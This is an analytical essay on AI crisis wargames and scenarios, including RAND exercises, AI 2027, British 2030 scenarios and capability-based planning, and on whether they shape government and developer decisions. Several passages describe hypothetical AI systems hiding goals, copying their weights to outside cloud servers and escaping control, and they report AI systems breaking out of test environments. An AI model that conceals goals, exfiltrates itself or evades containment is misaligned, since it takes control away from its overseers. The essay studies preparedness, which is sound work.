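| *Robot Insurgency* | Uncontrolled AI agents attack computer-controlled machines | 4 | Played over two months from spring 2025 |
| *Viral Uplift* | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic | 10 | Published April 2026 |
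| *Societal Warfare* | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | 7 | Played June 2025 to April 2026 |
| *Economic Crisis* and *Business and Civil Society* | AI disrupts jobs, public finances and society | 26 | Played April 2025 to May 2026 |
| *Cyber Surprise* and four other scenarios | AI advances faster than governments can manage it | 26 | Played June 2025 to February 2026 |
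| European games | Harmful effects of AI in Europe | 17 | Played October 2025 to February 2026 |

These figures add up to 96 games, but the true number is probably lower because *Business and Civil Society* appears in both sets of 26, and some European games may also appear twice. RAND says it has run hundreds of games, so these reports describe only part of the series.

The number of players and who they were matter as much as the number of games. *Viral Uplift* had 119 players, including senior government officials, analysts and experts. The *Societal Warfare* players included law students, academics and former federal officials. Of the 50 players in *Robot Insurgency*, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

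The mix of players also varied between runs. One *Robot Insurgency* group consisted entirely of current or former officials. In another, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues wanted a range of backgrounds and often note when all four groups raised a point, which makes it less likely that only one kind of player cared about it. But they do not compare officials' answers with analysts' answers. If only the analysts wanted a back channel to China, for example, a president's real advisers might not think of one.

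RAND has also reached people who could act on what they learn. Sunnylands (2026), a Californian retreat centre, reports a "cyber surprise" exercise at a meeting it held with RAND in May 2026. The guests included senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff and leaders from several AI developers. Involving such people gives an exercise a better chance of affecting decisions, though Alpha-a's directors also had the authority to act and its exercise still stalled.

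### What players asked for across scenarios

As expected, players mostly wanted different things depending on whether they faced a pandemic, a cyberattack or mass unemployment. The requests they had in common are more interesting because they may be robust options.

| Scenario | Needs concerning AI systems and companies | Other needs | Question that divided or troubled players |
|---|---|---|---|
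| *Two Moonshots* | Quick checks on claims about AGI, and a framework for working with developers | Investment and energy for American developers | Does the first country to reach AGI gain a lasting advantage? |
| *Robot Insurgency* | Rapid analysis of unfamiliar models, perhaps with developers' help | Attribution, selective shutdowns and backup systems | Who carried out the attack? |
| *Viral Uplift* | Monitoring of the spread of dangerous capabilities | Disease surveillance and early warning, the highest priority | Is it better to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them? |
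| *Societal Warfare* | A clearer view of frontier AI development | Faster attribution and better coordination with states and allies | Where does protest end and foreign interference begin? |
| Economic games | Independent evaluation of frontier AI | Up-to-date data on jobs and emergency spending powers | Should the country adopt AI faster to keep up with China, or slow down to protect stability at home? |

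The most common need is for governments to find out what AI systems can do without relying on developers' accounts. In *Two Moonshots*, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support, so officials must judge a claim that would benefit the company if they believed it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that raised a related concern, because governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share.

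This agreement is encouraging, but the five findings aren't independent, because the same organisation wrote all five crises and guided the discussions. RAND designed its series to find out which issues players needed to understand, which capabilities they wished they had and which playbooks someone should write. Players who spend two hours looking for missing capabilities will find some. They also didn't have to stay within a budget, so they could ask for both a new disease surveillance system and a team of model analysts.

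The requests would be more informative if the organisers gave players 100 points to divide among the proposed capabilities, as Phadnis and colleagues did with transport investments. A government could then see which capabilities players still requested when they had to give something up.

### How one assumption changes the advice

*Two Moonshots* provides the clearest evidence that players' advice depends heavily on whether they think the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive and lasting lead. In the same scenario, players who thought so wanted to act aggressively, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously than other players the options that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

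Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that how much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who defines AGI as a useful research assistant has less reason to hurry than someone who defines it as a system that will soon outclass every army.

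The players could not settle this disagreement by discussing the crisis longer, because the scenario did not supply the facts about AI that they disagreed on. If an organiser reported only the majority's advice, the report would mostly reflect how many players believed in a first-mover advantage. Inviting different players could reverse the recommendation even if no one had learned anything new.

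In the AI Futures game, one player's assumptions even determine what the AI does. In a hypothetical session, a company's executives let their AI manage security so that the engineers can work on the next model. The AI's player decides that it shares the company's goals, so it does the job well and the company keeps its lead. The players leave feeling they made a sensible choice.

The same session could end differently if the AI's player decided that the AI had a hidden goal of its own. The executives would see the same test results and make the same choice, but the AI would use its access to copy itself to computers outside the company. The executives would have been equally careful in both sessions. The result would change because of a goal that the AI's player made up and the executives could not see.

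The executives' behaviour before the handover could be informative, even though neither version shows whether a real AI would have hidden goals. An observer could record whether the executives asked for more tests, kept a way to take back control or heard from someone who opposed the plan. If most groups hand over security without doing any of these things, that is a finding about how people make such decisions, whatever the AI's player decides afterwards.

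Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, is among the participants who have published accounts of the AI Futures game. A player's account can describe reasoning that an organiser would miss, especially when the player has kept the AI's intentions secret from everyone else. But each account describes one person's experience with one group of players, and people deeply affected by a session are probably more likely to write about it than those who found it dull.

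### What gets lost between the game and the report

After-action reports are the main public record of RAND's games, and they simplify a great deal. At *Robot Insurgency*, notetakers recorded both the capabilities players asked for and those their discussion implied would be useful. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a former deputy secretary demanded an item on the final list or an analyst inferred it from a vague remark.

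Smith and colleagues usually say how many of the four groups raised a point, but not how many people agreed with it, so a finding that appears in "all exercises" could come from one persuasive player in each group. They also made small changes to the scenario and its suggested responses between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes the four runs harder to compare.

RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes from the 26 economic games, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. Such a tool is good at finding recurring themes but may be worse at noticing a single unusual objection, which could be the most valuable thing anyone said in two hours. Readers would have more reason to trust the synthesis if a second team had coded a sample of the notes by hand and published how often the two versions agreed.

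Reports can also present players' opinions as findings about the world. RAND's *Societal Warfare* says players "found" that hostile propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. The players were reasoning about a fictional public that RAND had described to them, and nobody in the game was a target of propaganda. Their explanation may be true, and research on real propaganda could test it.

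Girven writes that the games are beginning to show how decision quality changes as technology speeds up. To demonstrate this, researchers would need a standard for judging decisions and similar groups playing the same crisis at different speeds, not just notes on what players said. RAND's format could support such a study because it is short and cheap to repeat.

The reports mix players' requests with the organisers' recommendations. Players in the economic games feared that workers would lose their jobs faster than retraining programmes could respond. The published advice includes trying out shorter working weeks and a universal basic income before a crisis. Both might address that fear, but a minister should know whether experienced officials proposed them during the games or the organisers added them later.

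### Did the games change players' minds?

*Intelligence Rising* is meant partly to change what players believe. Its designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. The designers later judged that the game's pace had been closer to reality than their original estimates.

That outcome supports the designers' choice, but changing players' minds is not enough to make a game a success. Had AI progress stalled after 2020, the same game would have made players' beliefs less accurate, and they might have found it just as convincing. A game that presents only one speed of AI progress could sway its players much as randomly assigned scenarios swayed the American transport experts.

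The facilitators report large changes in players' views. Players who arrived confident about the future of AI came to appreciate how uncertain it was. Their worries shifted from privacy and disinformation to catastrophes. They also learned that good intentions could fail when other teams had different goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues label these as impressions from talking to players during and immediately after games. The shift in worries is especially hard to interpret because the game introduces more dangerous technologies as it goes on.

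The facilitators also became more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. These are substantial changes, and people seldom mention the second unprompted. But each facilitator had run 15 to 20 games and had repeatedly watched the same rules produce similar disasters.

None of these published accounts reports measuring players' beliefs before and after a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a separate study of *Intelligence Rising* players, using surveys and interviews, was under way. Smith and colleagues don't mention giving *Robot Insurgency* players a questionnaire or contacting them later. Those players were asked to reconsider their first recommendations, but only after learning who carried out the attack, so a changed recommendation doesn't necessarily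 show better judgment.

RAND also chose many of its players because they already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the views they expressed may predate the game.

A short survey could measure how a game changes players' views. Before the briefing, each player could privately estimate the probability of a serious loss of control over AI in the next five years and divide a fixed budget among ten possible preparations. Players could answer again at the end of the game and three months later. People who accepted an invitation but could not attend would make a reasonable comparison group, because they had shown similar interest. With 119 players, *Viral Uplift* was large enough to detect at least a big change, and the questions would have added perhaps ten minutes to each two-hour session.

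## AI scenarios and exercises in government decisions

Several governments have written AI scenarios or sent serving officials to exercises. A survey might show that a crisis game changed its players' minds, but policy changes only when someone rewrites a plan, a rule or a budget. The published accounts contain far more about what officials discussed than about what their departments did afterwards.

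### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

Between April and September 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, consulted more than 50 experts for a paper about the most capable AI models. The paper included several scenarios for the years up to 2030. Officials could have used it to prepare for the international summit on AI safety that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park that November, but the dates alone don't show that they did. Because a summit takes months to arrange, the government must have been planning this one while the office was still gathering evidence, so the scenarios are unlikely to have prompted the decision to hold it. They may still have influenced the agenda or the ministers' briefings.

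The Government Office for Science published a full set of five scenarios in April 2025. The office hoped the set would help officials develop policies resilient to risks, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Jobs | Safety and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Losses in certain sectors and roles | Security measures contain most harms |
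| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable losses | Security measures fail to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Many new roles, stable unemployment | Systems are mostly secure under international standards |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Unemployment as high as in a recession | Systems mostly do as intended, but serious misuse persists |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Unemployment higher than in a recession | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

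The office built the first set from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Its staff removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The new set uses six uncertainties because the office now treats job losses separately from how widely people use AI.

Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the plan could work because many new roles appear. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and many sectors have almost stopped hiring beginners, so retrained workers would have few office jobs to apply for. Work that needs physical presence or human contact holds up fairly well in both scenarios, so training people for that work would be a more robust option.

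Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword that departments have used the first set of scenarios "across government" to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name a policy that changed because of them. Her statement is good evidence that officials found the scenarios useful, which is an effect on reaction, but a department can test a policy against five futures, find serious problems and still leave the policy unchanged. If a British AI policy did change after 2023, other explanations would have to be ruled out, including the rapid advances in AI, much higher investment and new geopolitical situation that the office lists as its reasons for rewriting the scenarios.

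The scenarios deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add their own policy and see what difference it makes. This is a sensible way to test policies, but officials must do most of the analysis themselves. The office describes the scenarios as broad and encourages policy teams to write more specific versions for their own sectors, though teams with tight deadlines may never do so.

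### A state-backed model in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Shamir and colleagues ran their European exercises for senior officials in three countries, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for huge cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion.

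In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The officials could have pressured FlowGPT's developer, but they had no such leverage over the new model.

The most informative result was that officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed point at which AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds among the priorities that came out of the discussions. Organisers could test whether thresholds help by giving one to only some groups in advance and timing how long each group takes to act.

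Officials also wanted developers to share more information, and the report suggests using public funding and procurement as leverage. A ministry could require this information in its next contract, and anyone comparing the old and new contracts could see the change.

Shamir and colleagues published these priorities on 1 July 2026. The priorities are evidence of how officials reacted to the exercises, and possibly of what they believed their governments needed, but not of what those governments then did. Any later change will also be hard to attribute to the exercises. According to the host of a Lawfare podcast, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their testing environments that same month and hacked outside organisations. If Germany adopts a crisis threshold next year, those attacks will be at least as good an explanation as the FlowGPT exercise.

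### Canada's one-day workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a full day of AI scenarios. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five futures that the group considered:

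- AI progress stalls.
- AI falls short of AGI but makes society more fragile.
- Two or more rivals control superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- A single actor controls superintelligent AI.
- Superintelligent AI escapes human control.

The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This may well be right, but the choice of scenarios made it a likely conclusion. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, and the organisers picked them to draw attention to neglected risks. They also sent participants a background paper in advance.

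The recommendations range from stronger cyberdefences to preventing anyone in the world from building AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what they heard but not who said it, so readers can't tell whether an intelligence official, a researcher or an organiser wanted a halt to AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that their text does not necessarily reflect the views of participants or their organisations, so it is not a statement of Canadian policy.

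The documented effect is again on participants' reactions. The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop, which gave it a route into government. But co-hosting also suggests that the office was already concerned, and that concern, rather than the workshop, could explain anything it did later. The report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop, although it states that AGI could be as little as one or two years away.

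### An American playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber agency, provides a clearer sequence from exercise to official document. CISA held AI exercises with industry in 2024, and a playbook followed in January 2025. This case reaches the document level, one step further than the British, European and Canadian cases.

The sequence still doesn't show what the exercises contributed. An agency that has already decided to write a playbook may hold exercises to help draft it, so the exercises could have improved the text without being the reason it exists. Comparing the playbook with a draft from before the exercises would show which parts changed. Showing an effect on decisions as well would require an incident in which companies or officials did something because it was in the playbook.

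### *AI 2027* and the vice president

Official exercises usually reach a few dozen people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, have read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario.

*AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages and describes the future month by month. In the story, AI companies automate their own research in 2027. An American company called OpenBrain uses a system named Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares the company's goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, so OpenBrain can either continue and risk losing control of its AI, or shut Agent-4 down and give up its lead. The story has two endings, human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The argument depends only on companies and governments being more afraid of falling behind than of losing control.

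Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that each step in *AI 2027* was its authors' best guess at what would most likely happen next. The scenario is therefore also a forecast. The whole path can be improbable even if each step is the most likely one, as in the six-step story about a halt to training runs.

Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, which shows that the scenario reached someone with real power. He spoke to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in Rome in May 2025, and part of the interview covered his worries about AI (Catholic News Agency, 2025). *AI #117*, a post on the blog thezvi, cites Vance as a reason to write essays, since someone like him might read them.

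The government's next actions don't look like those of people persuaded by *AI 2027*. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* quotes the plan's judgment that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and reports progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. The administration could evidently act on AI when it wanted to, but its stated aim was to win the kind of race that ends badly in *AI 2027*.

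Vance has since sounded more wary. In the summer of 2026 he told a Christian podcaster that there was "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. *AI 2027* may have contributed to his unease, but he was talking about certain uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, not the danger in the story. His religious faith is a more obvious source. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking on jobs might become policy.

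People can also read a frightening scenario and do nothing about it. Douthat told Kokotajlo on the podcast *Interesting Times* that *AI 2027* had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before he turned to his job and his children and set it aside. This resembles what Janis and Mann call defensive avoidance, although Douthat, a newspaper columnist, has little power to prevent an intelligence explosion and may have been right to get on with his work. An official could react the same way, so the fact that officials have read a scenario doesn't show that it affected their decisions.

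The only evidence that the scenario affected Vance is therefore that he paid attention to it. Nobody has published a measurement of his beliefs before and after reading it, or documented a link between the scenario and any of his decisions.

### Could a story about a race help to start one?

Critics often object that scenarios like *AI 2027* may encourage the race they describe. Sarma and colleagues list the more general problem that forecasts can shape what they predict as a limitation of current forecasting methods.

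Suppose an American official has to choose between slowing AI development and racing. She values slowing down at 10 if China slows down too, and at 0 if China races. She values racing at 6 whatever China does. Slowing down is the better choice only if she thinks China is more than 60 per cent likely to slow down too. She puts the chance at 70 per cent, so she prefers to slow down.

She then reads a scenario in which a Chinese company is always two months behind and never stops. Her estimate falls to 50 per cent, so racing now looks better. If Chinese officials reason the same way, her decision to race gives them a reason to race too, and the scenario has helped cause the race it describes.

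However, the same story might convince her that racing is dangerous. If she now values racing at 4 instead of 6, slowing down is better whenever the chance of Chinese restraint is above 40 per cent, so she still prefers it at 50 per cent. The overall effect depends on which part of the story she believes, and the worst case is a reader who accepts what it says about China but dismisses what it says about losing control. Players in RAND's *Two Moonshots* divided along similar lines.

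There is little evidence that *AI 2027* pushed any government towards a race. American officials already had other reasons to think in terms of a race before it appeared. The Government Office for Science points to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release in January 2025 of a system that had cost far less to train than Western ones, and to an American shift towards growth and global leadership. It would be inconsistent to blame *AI 2027* for the Action Plan's language because of timing but refuse to credit it with good policies for the same reason. The objection that such scenarios encourage a race also applies to official work, because Britain's Take-Off scenario describes an arms race whose participants neglect safety.

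### The case for writing down what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a plan for AI to test it by writing a concrete, plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. In the paper's view, many plans would fail this test, including "beat China in an AGI race". The paper quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a year's lead. The winner could sabotage Chinese projects, try to buy China off, or just enjoy fast growth until China caught up. People who have to write that part of the story may find that winning solves less than they had assumed. This partly answers the objection about races, but only for readers who go on to ask what the winner would do with its lead.

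Another example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. Such a law might prevent some risky product launches, but the threat of a lawsuit will hardly matter if OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4 with a rival two months behind. Supporters of liability could reply that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, and that courts would still be working in that case. The paper accepts this reply and suggests that one benefit of the method is to shift the argument to which future is more plausible.

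The best-documented change of mind in their essay came while they were drafting a scenario about a treaty between the United States and China. They realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include an emergency programme to develop that technology, and made verification a higher priority in their own policy work. This fits Wack's view that people learn most from scenarios they build themselves. It also suggests that an official would gain more from writing two pages about her own policy than from reading 50 pages by someone else.

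The paper acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. Readers may argue about minor details because a story doesn't show which ones matter. Busy officials can absorb a list of principles faster than a narrative. Writers may become overconfident about a future they have described in detail, or choose policies that work only in that future. To address this last problem, the paper recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points, which makes the method similar to ordinary scenario planning.

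In 2026 the group applied the method to its own recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China then agree to a deal that both can verify. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the American government follows the group's advice. That assumption is reasonable for testing what the advice would achieve, but the scenario does not test whether any government would take it. *FP! Week In Review #41* argues that the deal with China is so absurd a premise that it undermines the whole scenario.

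Kokotajlo now thinks the story should have included serious domestic regulation before the deal, because a country that already restrains its own companies would find it easier to reach an agreement. He was also encouraged that, after *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development. He didn't claim that the scenario led them to sign, and the hacking incidents in July would be a strong alternative explanation.

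### From a scenario to something a government can do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason why governments make so little use of AI scenarios: nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. The paper proposes borrowing a method from defence and homeland security, in which planners start with many possible crises and work out which capabilities each would require.

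The usual alternative to scenario exercises is to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Influenza topped Britain's national risk assessment in the years before Covid-19. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such rules exclude the risks that advanced AI is likely to create.

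Mengesha and colleagues' method requires a varied set of scenarios. In an older American set, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues use four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They vary three yes-or-no features within each type, which gives eight combinations per type. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has begun to improve itself.

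Take-Off, the most extreme British scenario, mentions a leaked memo which suggests that an AI system tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. The story then moves on to other subjects. Mengesha and colleagues consider a similar event, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need.

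Suppose a developer notices a strange transfer of data on Monday morning. By noon a copy of the model is running on machines at one cloud company, and by Wednesday it has spread to five companies in three countries. One capability that might help is the power to make a cloud company cut off particular machines. The method has five criteria for assessing it. The answers here are invented for illustration.

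| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes, once the copy is running on rented machines |
| Effectiveness (1 to 3) | Would it change the course of the crisis? | 3, while only one company hosts the copy |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes, because the developer can't switch off another company's machines |
| Externalities (1 to 3) | How much harm would using it cause? | 2, because other customers may lose service |
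| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No, because finding the legal power and the right contact would take too long |

Mengesha and colleagues make these ratings for different moments. They judge effectiveness as of the earliest moment when the government has a reason to act and can reach its target, which here is Monday afternoon. They judge whether a government could improvise as of the last moment before delay makes things worse, which might be Tuesday night.

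In their scheme, a capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. This capability meets all three conditions. Officials could then write the requirement as a sentence: within four hours of a credible report, at any time of day, a named agency can order any cloud company in the country to isolate specified machines, and can check that it has complied. Government lawyers would then know what power to draft, and the finance ministry could estimate the cost of keeping staff on duty. An exercise could test whether the agency meets the four-hour limit. Officials would also see a gap in the requirement, since an order to domestic companies would not reach the copies abroad.

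Mengesha and colleagues have only tried the method on a small scale. They rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each no more than twice. All but one of the 13 needed preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might adopt. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32 per cent.

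In some loss-of-control scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues rated 12 of the 13 capabilities as indispensable, though they describe the numbers as illustrative. If they are right, a government that prepares ten of the 12 may still fail. But a list that rates almost everything as indispensable doesn't help a minister who can fund only three items choose among them, and other raters might have been less strict. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, even with only one rater.

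The results also depend on how fast AI advances. Every scenario in the collection fits at least two of Britain's five futures, but only 14 per cent fit Slow Burn. If progress slows, much of the preparation may prove unnecessary. The method doesn't establish when a government should start spending, a limit that Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge.

### Demand, time and ownership

A list of capabilities can go unused as easily as a scenario. The company cases and the pandemic exercises suggest that either is more likely to be used when someone in authority wants an answer, there is time to act on it, and someone is responsible for following up.

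| Case | Demand | Time | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| British scenarios | Departments regularly ask for them | Outsiders waited until April 2025 for the full set from 2023 | Each policy team must work out its own response |
| European exercises | Senior officials took part | The priorities came out only in July 2026 | The organisers can't act for the three governments |
| Canadian workshop | The Privy Council Office was co-host | The report took at least nine months | The advice is for governments in general |
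| CISA exercises | The agency was working with industry on AI | The playbook followed by January 2025 | CISA had its own field of responsibility |
| *AI 2027* | Millions of readers, but no government client | The story left officials about two years | No official had to respond |

Ownership appears strongest in CISA's case, which is also the one that led to an official document, a playbook. One case is weak support for a theory, and a playbook is much easier to produce than a law or a budget, but the pattern fits the older evidence. Officials' demand was also present in some form in most of the other cases, so demand alone was evidently not enough to produce an official document.

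State laws may soon make it harder to avoid the question of who is responsible for responding to an AI incident. California's frontier AI law, which includes incident reporting, took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can find the cause, contain the damage and repair it. An official who receives a report that a model has copied itself will need to know right away whom to call.

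Sarma and colleagues think this kind of planning rarely develops without senior direction. Britain already has a process that could provide some of that direction. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a national assessment of 23 response capabilities with help from the Government Office for Science, so the people who write the AI scenarios already work with the people who check whether the country can cope. According to Mengesha and colleagues, however, no body is responsible for working out, across departments, which capabilities an AI crisis would require. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which contacts the government already has with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Both steps would cost very little.

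Choosing a lead institution would fix only part of the problem. The institution's work could stall if its staff were moved to another emergency, as happened with the flu board set up after Exercise Cygnus, so it would also need staff whom ministers cannot reassign.

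## Scenario exercises inside AI developers

AI developers can act on a scenario much faster than governments. A chief executive can delay a training run without new legislation, and already has the test results that officials must ask for. But developers publish little about their exercises, so outsiders know far more about what the companies did after the incidents of 2026 than about what they had rehearsed.

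### Planning for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios news article, is the most detailed public account. It reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

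The scenario is mostly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats will be stronger after the midterm elections and will try to shut AI down quickly. They expect an ageing Congress to struggle with the technology and a fragile economy to suffer if data centre construction slows. It would also be impossible to take back the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The planning may therefore have changed how the companies lobby, but Curi describes no change to a training run, a release or a security measure.

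A developer's scenario exercise could affect government decisions, as Shell's ideas did after the 1973 oil embargo began. A developer with a draft bill ready the day after a cyberattack might have more influence than it had in years of ordinary lobbying, even if its own model had caused the attack.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" in which they work through a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say who takes part, what the scenarios are or whether anything has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

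### Safety drills and published scenarios

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first safety framework, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee with members from across the company, would call for the drills, and a dedicated Preparedness team would manage them. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to show how its default responses would hold up under pressures from its own business and culture.

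Testing for business pressure is a good idea because such pressure can make an otherwise well-designed exercise fail. The organizers of a drill could give one player a launch date she has promised to investors, then see whether she still stops the launch when the safety team reports a problem. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an after-action report on any drill or said how many it has held.

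In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is indirect evidence about what the drills achieved, because anyone rehearsing an attack by OpenAI's own agents on another company would soon have had to ask whom to tell and when. Either the drills didn't cover such an attack, or they did and nobody turned the answer into a policy. OpenAI may also have preferred to decide case by case, and by that September it was working on a policy.

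OpenAI has also joined exercises run by others. In June 2024 it took part with Microsoft and Nvidia in what Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants left thinking that such an attack needed a different playbook from an ordinary hack, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published its playbook seven months later. That playbook is easier to trace to the exercise than any change at the companies.

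There is even less evidence that developers have used published scenarios, although some of their staff have encountered them. Four of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games took place at AI companies, and leaders from several developers attended RAND's "cyber surprise" exercise in May 2026. Many people at these companies have probably read *AI 2027*. However, no developer appears to have credited any of these with changing a plan. The May exercise would be the best one to investigate, because real cyber incidents followed within two months. A researcher could ask the leaders who attended whether they handled those incidents differently from colleagues who did not attend.

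### How a safety framework turns a scenario into a commitment

Imagined futures have had their clearest effect on developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI chose the risks in its 2023 framework by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. With this method, a developer starts from a harmful future and works out what capability a model would need to cause it. The developer then sets a threshold for that capability and promises a safeguard if a model reaches it. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* finds a similar structure in the 2025 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

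The table simplifies three entries from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Imagined future | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks become far more common | High: a model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model, and put safeguards in place before releasing it or using it on a large scale inside the company |
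| A single attacker causes a catastrophe | Critical: without human help, a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| AI improves itself faster than people can oversee it | Critical: for several months, progress equal to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The same halt |

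The main advantage of such a plan is that executives accept the rule before they know which product it will delay, when nobody's bonus depends on breaking it yet. They also only have to agree on what to do if a model becomes capable enough to cause the harmful future, not on how likely that future is.

OpenAI staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, so the conditional commitment does not take effect automatically. A board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI can also rewrite the thresholds. In 2023, a model had to find flaws "across all software projects" to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI made the threshold more cautious by lowering it to flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion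 as a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI gives one example of the plan working before any disaster. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and tighten security. This is the clearest sign that a scenario, once turned into a threshold, guided a developer's actions. But the account is OpenAI's own, and a company about to release a model with stronger biological skills might have taken the same steps without a framework.

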